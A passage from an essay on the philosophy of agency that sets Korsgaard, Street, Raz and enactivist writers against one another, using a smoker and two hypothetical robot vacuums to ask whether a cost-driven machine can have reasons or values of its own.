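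Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that because people can step back from an urge and ask whether to act on it, its strength doesn't determine whether they should. The urge gives them a reason only if they can endorse acting on it, given the principles and roles by which they understand themselves. If the smoker has thought it over and rejected the urge, it gives them no reason to have another cigarette, although it may well cause them to have one.

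An agent that adds up its costs weighs a rejected urge instead of ignoring it. Suppose the urge lowers the cost of smoking by 3 and the smoker's disapproval raises it by 2. The total is −1, so the agent smokes. If disapproval raised the cost by 4, the agent wouldn't smoke, but the urge would still count for 3. On Korsgaard's view, it should count for nothing. The philosopher Joseph Raz called reasons not to act on certain other reasons "exclusionary". A designer could imitate an exclusionary reason by writing a cost function that ignores the craving whenever the state includes a resolution to quit. The agent would then behave like a smoker who keeps a resolution to quit, but the designer, not the agent, would have decided which urges to exclude.

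Byrnes's account raises a serious difficulty for Korsgaard. If endorsing something is just another thought with a positive valence, it is unclear why the endorsement should have authority over the urge. He also thinks reflection is biased. When someone says "I'm going to quit", the thought that produces the words is mostly about saying them and how a listener will react. People's professed values therefore lean towards whatever wins approval. Reflection may also never settle, because coming to like a way of thinking changes how the person thinks afterwards.

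Korsgaard can reply that this explains where an endorsement comes from but doesn't answer the smoker's question of what to do. Byrnes more or less agrees, writing that the absence of a true morality would be no reason to sit down rather than seek justice, because both wants come from valence and the person still has to choose. The bias is a better objection because it makes endorsement weak evidence of what someone would accept after careful thought, particularly if they have just announced the endorsement to a friend.

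Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that reasons depend on the agent's own standpoint, but does not share her hope that reflection leads everyone to the same basic principles. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she asks how evolution's influence on people's values relates to moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence for people's values to be anywhere near the truth. The alternative, that evolution favoured ancestors who perceived those truths, is a poor scientific explanation, because caring for one's children helps them survive whether or not it is morally right. Street concludes that value depends on what creatures value. On her constructivist view, a person has a reason to do something if this follows from their own values together with the facts.

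For Street, too, the smoker probably has most reason to quit, since health, money and family usually matter more to smokers than a cigarette does. But a smoker who cared about none of these could have a reason to smoke, and a perfectly consistent torturer could have reasons to torture. Street accepts these consequences, but many philosophers see them as grounds for rejecting the theory. Korsgaard tries to avoid them by arguing that anyone who acts on reasons must value their own humanity, and therefore everyone else's.

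Sripada's slides describe an agent that tests this hope. Its built-in reward is for doing whatever serves its own interests. Being an excellent reasoner, it works out that it couldn't want everyone to deceive others for selfish ends. This conclusion doesn't influence its behaviour, because nothing in its reward makes such conclusions matter. An agent rewarded for doing whatever morality requires would act on the same reasoning. The example shows that good reasoning won't by itself make a fixed-cost agent good, though it doesn't show that Korsgaard is wrong about what the selfish agent has reason to do.

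### Two robots and a flat battery

Another tradition holds that a machine can lack something more basic than the ability to reflect, namely a stake in what happens to it. Hans Jonas argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that a living thing exists only by constantly replacing its own material. It has to keep taking in food, so some things are good or bad for it whatever anyone else thinks. A guided torpedo corrects its course towards a ship, but the purpose belongs to the people who fired it, and the torpedo itself has nothing at stake.

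Enactivists, who approach the mind by starting from living organisms, developed this idea. Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that self-production alone only separates being alive from being dead. For conditions to be better or worse, an organism must also detect that it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive and act to stay within them, as a bacterium does when it swims towards sugar. In *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009), Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke made both ideas requirements for artificial agents. The system must generate and maintain its own identity, and it must regulate its behaviour to stay within the limits of its survival. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed a less demanding version in 2019, with robots made of soft, sensor-filled materials that can be damaged and have to look after themselves. They suggested that such machines might develop something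 like feelings.

Two hypothetical robot vacuums have the same cost function and world model. When the first robot's battery runs flat, it permanently loses everything it has learned. The manufacturer backs up the second robot every night and will load its memory into a new body. With 30% charge in the living room, both robots predict the same states, give them the same costs and set off down the hall, so their behaviour doesn't show which one can perish.

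Suppose a programming error gives a flat battery a cost of −1 instead of 1. Both robots drain their batteries. The second wakes up in a new body the next morning, but the first is gone. An enactivist can say that the first robot's cost function was wrong by the standard of what was good for that robot, and not merely different from what the engineer intended. There was no such independent standard for the vacuum's 2.

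But being fragile doesn't give the first robot a stake in its own survival, just as it doesn't give a vase one. The robot doesn't make its own parts or hold itself together, so it fails Froese and Ziemke's first requirement. To meet that requirement, a robot would have to do something like grow and repair its own casing and motors, and its cost function would have to help keep that process going.

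The usual reply to enactivism is that people don't choose their own hunger either, since evolution installed it much as an engineer installs a cost. Sripada extends this point to any agent that learns from reward. If its reward function favours cheese over grapes, it can choose grapes only through ignorance or error. Learning can't reverse the preference, because the reward function determines what counts as an improvement. Adding a higher-level function to select the first would raise the same problem. He concludes that such agents are not truly responsible for what they do. The same would follow for people if they are reinforcement learners, which he treats as an open question. So if robots' values aren't their own because of who installed them, the same may be true of people's values.

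Enactivists can answer that an animal's hunger is its own because hunger now helps keep the animal alive, whatever process first produced it. This works for hunger, but many inherited drives don't help keep the animal alive. Tooby and colleagues mention that a male praying mantis continues to mate after the female has bitten off its head. Natural selection favoured whatever spread the mantis's genes, and survival mattered only as far as it helped do that. Parents who risk their lives for their children aren't mistaken about what matters to them, so self-maintenance can't be the source of all their norms.

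Some enactivists extend the idea to habits, which also sustain themselves, since each repetition makes the next more likely. A smoking habit, for example, thrives under some conditions and dies out under others, and an evening without cigarettes is bad for it. But a smoker who wants to quit is right to ignore what is good for the habit. A self-sustaining process can therefore give rise to a norm without giving the person who hosts it any reason to follow that norm.

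The same gap would remain in a robot that really maintained itself. A low battery would be bad for it without anyone having to decide so. But its owners might want it to stay out of the nursery while the baby naps, and its need to maintain itself would not make the baby's sleep matter to it.
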